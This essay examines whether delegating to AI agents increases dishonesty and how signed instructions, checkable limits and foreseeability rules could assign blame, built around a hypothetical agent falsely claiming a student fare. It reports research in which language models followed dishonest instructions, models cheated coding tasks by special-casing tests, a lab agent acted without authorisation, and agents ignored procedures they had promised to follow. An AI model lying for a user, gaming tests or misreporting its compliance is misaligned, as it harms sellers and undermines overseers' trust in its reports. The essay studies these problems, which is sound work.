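Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point they reported. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to delegate the reports to a simple program. In the second, with 801 people, delegation was optional, and about half of those given the option delegated. Apart from the first row, the table counts only those who delegated in the second study.

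| How people reported | What they had to specify | Participants in studies 1 and 2 | Honest in both studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By themselves | Each number | 152 and 205 | About 95% |
| Through explicit rules | The number to report for each possible roll | 142 and 104 | About 75% |
| Through training data | One of three sets of example reports | 150 and 103 | About 50% |
| Through a broad goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 153 and 99 | About 15% |

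The last figure may be too high, because Köbis and colleagues counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy as a cheat. But the main findings held when they looked at the size of the reported rolls instead.

However, the dial left little ambiguity. The only way to earn more from a die roll is to misreport it, so a judge who saw the dial at "maximize profit" would know what the participant wanted. A plane ticket is different because there are many honest ways to pay less. The result suggests that people cheat more readily when they don't have to ask for it explicitly, but it doesn't show that a record of their choice would have protected them.

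The effect was much weaker when people wrote their instructions in sentences, as they do with today's agents. When 390 participants used their own words, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, judging by the reports the writers said they wanted, which is about the same as with explicit rules. Some writers hinted, including one quoted in Scientific American who told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Independent readers classed 40% of the instructions as dishonest, so they either noticed hints that the writers wouldn't admit to or saw hints that weren't there.

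Köbis and colleagues then had 975 people and several language models carry out the instructions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, people obeyed 42% of the fully dishonest instructions and machines obeyed 93%. In a similar experiment on reporting taxable income, the rates were 26% and 61%. Many of the human agents refused even though they earned a bonus for doing what the instructions' writer wanted.

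The models in that study, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer models differ widely from one another. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated on a coding task, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found cheating in 64% of 2,640 coding episodes across 44 model versions, nearly always by writing a special case into the code. Neither study involved lying to a seller, but they suggest that the same vague instruction could be fairly safe with one agent and reckless with another.

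### How delegation shifts blame

People used each other this way long before they had machines. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide. Recipients got much less when agents decided, in many cases close to nothing. The people hiring didn't need to tell agents to be selfish, since they could choose agents who tended to give little.

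Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how blame for an unfair decision shifts when someone delegates it. Four players shared 20 points. The first player could choose a fair split (5 each), choose an unfair one (9 each for the first two players and 1 each for the others), or let the second player decide. One of the other two could then pay a point to take away up to seven. First players who chose the unfair split themselves received 4.27 penalty points on average. When they delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, the first player received 1.31 and the second received 3.96. When punishment was possible, 56% of first players delegated, compared with 17% when it was not.

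In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. When it did, the first player received 2.98 penalty points, compared with 4.64 for choosing that split directly. An AI agent is like the second player because it decides how to carry out an instruction, but it is also like the die because fining it would serve no purpose.

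Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that people who made selfish choices through an intermediary were punished less, even when the intermediary had no power to make the outcome fair. But Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame?*, found that when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision and there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more. Delegation can also make people less selfish, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports for a game in which a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

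When the delegate is an AI, vague instructions do seem to reduce the blame on the user. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants a story in which an AI makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 and the AI's at 47.4 if the user had ordered the hacking, and 49.7 and 73.7 if the user had asked only for money. The user who asked only for money had an innocuous goal, though, and one who had added "I don't care how" might have been blamed more. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people consider an unfair split less appropriate when it comes from a language model acting for someone than when it comes from a human.

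### A false student discount

Suppose the user signs the instruction "get me the best price, I don't care how" for the Tokyo flight. The airline charges USD 847, or USD 690 for students. The user is an accountant, but the agent tells the airline that the user is a student and buys the cheaper ticket. When the airline later demands the USD 157 difference, the user replies that they never told the agent to lie.

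A signature from the user's phone and a complete log make it easy to establish whose key signed the instruction, who approved it and whether the agent received it. Running the agent repeatedly with and without the vague wording could show whether that wording caused the agent's behavior. In a hypothetical test, if the agent lied in 40 of 100 runs with "I don't care how" and in 2 of 100 without it, the words clearly mattered.

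The signature can't settle whether the agent's action fits the user's instruction. "I don't care how" could include lying, but most people who say it probably mean that any airline or website will do. The signed record may even help the user, because it proves that the sentence they signed didn't ask for a lie. If the log is complete, it also rules out a second message that did. Without these records, the airline could reasonably suspect that the user sent such a message.

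Evidence from outside the instruction may be more useful. A user cannot plausibly deny responsibility after taking a borrowed student card to the airport, or after buying a fourth student fare when the airline had complained about the third. If the agent's memory contained the user's real job, the false claim contradicted information the agent already had, which points to a fault in the agent. If the user had once entered "student" in their profile, the false claim came from the user.

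Vague instructions are also common among people with nothing to hide. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a university lab whose agent had standing orders to "ask first" about anything uncertain and to "be resourceful before asking". The software gave neither order priority. The agent later took steps that nobody had authorised. Even a perfect record of its instructions would not settle whether it disobeyed or did as it was told.

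### Requiring checkable limits

An operator could refuse vague instructions and require limits that software can check. The die-roll experiments are the best evidence for this, because the first study assigned people to the interfaces at random and far more were honest with explicit rules than with the dial. Even so, about a quarter of those who wrote rules cheated, compared with about 5% of those who reported the rolls themselves.

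The limits also have to cover what the agent claims about the user. The signed purchase limits in payment systems cap the price, and a false student claim lowers it, so the USD 690 ticket would pass. A more useful limit would let the agent claim only discounts for which the user has supplied proof, such as a university credential. The airline could then check the proof before selling the ticket.

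The operator could also add its own ban to each instruction. Köbis and colleagues tried six warnings on four models. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. With that ban, cheating was no longer the most common response from any model, whereas three of the four still usually cheated after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. But the ban worked by naming the exact form of cheating, and an operator can't list every lie an agent might tell while shopping.

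Honest users would lose some of the benefit of having an agent. They would have to think about discounts before the search, and would miss any they were entitled to but hadn't proved. Many would also find filling in a form full of limits more trouble than booking the flight themselves.

### Signing the agent's plan

The agent can restate a vague instruction as a specific plan and ask the user to sign it, rather than asking the user to be more specific. The plan might be to compare fares on five websites, claim the student discount and pay up to USD 1,500. If the user is an accountant and not a student, signing this plan means they can no longer deny having approved the claim. An honest user can cross out the discount before signing.

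No experiment seems to have tested whether this stops people from being vague on purpose. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) examines agents that show users a plan before doing things like booking flights, but it covers trust, not honesty. The die-roll results offer some indirect support, since people cheated less when they had to write out the false reports, but signing a lie that an agent has already written may be easier than writing one.

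People also tend to adopt an agent's ideas as their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. A coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent favoured at each decision. The specialists followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. A user may therefore sincerely sign a plan that mostly reflects the agent's suggestions. This also gives a dishonest user a new excuse, that the lie was the agent's idea.

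The agent may not follow the plan, either. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) studies agents that promise to follow a procedure and then don't. In one experiment, compliance was 0% in all 45 sessions. People who read the agents' text without the tool-call logs were hardly better than chance at detecting the problem. Anyone who relies on a signed plan therefore also needs those logs.

Another difficulty is that the agent would probably discover the student fare during the search, so a plan signed beforehand might say only "apply available discounts", which is nearly as vague as the original sentence. A narrower rule looks more promising. The agent would have to show the user the exact statement and get a signature before telling a seller anything about the user that the user hasn't supplied.

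A full plan would take honest users time to read, and those who skim it may sign for a false claim they never noticed. The studies of approval prompts suggest that this would happen often. The operator could then use the signature to blame the user for something its own agent proposed.

### Holding users to foreseeable results

A court could instead ignore an instruction's wording and hold users responsible for whatever they could have foreseen. Some rules of attribution already consider what a user could reasonably expect. This approach would remove the incentive to word instructions vaguely, but someone would have to decide how much an ordinary user can foresee.

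Bartling and Fischbacher's measure of responsibility gives one way to think about it. Let *q* be the chance of the bad result before anyone acts, as an observer sees it, and β the higher chance once the user has delegated. If the bad result happens, the user's share of the responsibility is

(β − *q*) / (1 − *q*),

and the delegate has the rest. With invented values of *q* = 0.05 and β = 0.40, the user's share is 0.35/0.95, or about 37%. If the agent always lies when it reads "I don't care how", β is 1 and the user is fully responsible. In the experiments, this measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions.

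If the delegate counts as a die, the formula instead assigns all the responsibility to a user who raised the risk at all, because chance can't be responsible for anything. If an agent counts as more like a person, its share still has to fall on somebody who can pay, presumably the operator or the company that built it. Carro and Lagnado's participants seem open to this. They judged the developer a major cause of the harm, and they attributed less of it to the user when the story included the developer.

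For a real agent, β depends heavily on the model, as the cheating rates from 0% to 100% suggest. An operator that sees thousands of bookings can estimate it, but few shoppers can. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the user's ability to foresee the hacking at 42.3 out of 100 when the user had only set the goal, compared with 81 when the user had ordered the hacking.

Some users will know more about how their agent is likely to behave. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A shopper could likewise try three agents and keep the one that always gets student fares. The signed instruction would not show why the shopper chose that agent, but records of the earlier bookings might.

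Honest users would sometimes have to pay for misconduct that looks predictable only in hindsight, and cautious people might stop using agents for anything important. A fairer version would consider the wording of the instruction, so someone who wrote "don't claim anything untrue" would bear less of the loss than someone who wrote "I don't care how". It would also put the loss on the operator if it knew how often its agent lied and the user didn't.

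### Do signed records deter misuse?

No study appears to have tested whether signed records deter people from misusing agents. Köbis and colleagues mention that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, which could limit the rise in cheating, but didn't test this.

A proper test would randomly assign people to give signed or unsigned instructions, audit some of them and fine those who cheated. It would have to count hints as well as open requests to cheat, because signatures might mainly change how people ask. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the threat of punishment raised the share of fair decisions from 20% to 61%, but it also more than tripled delegation. Signed records could similarly reduce cheating overall while leading people who still want to cheat to give more instructions like "I don't care how."
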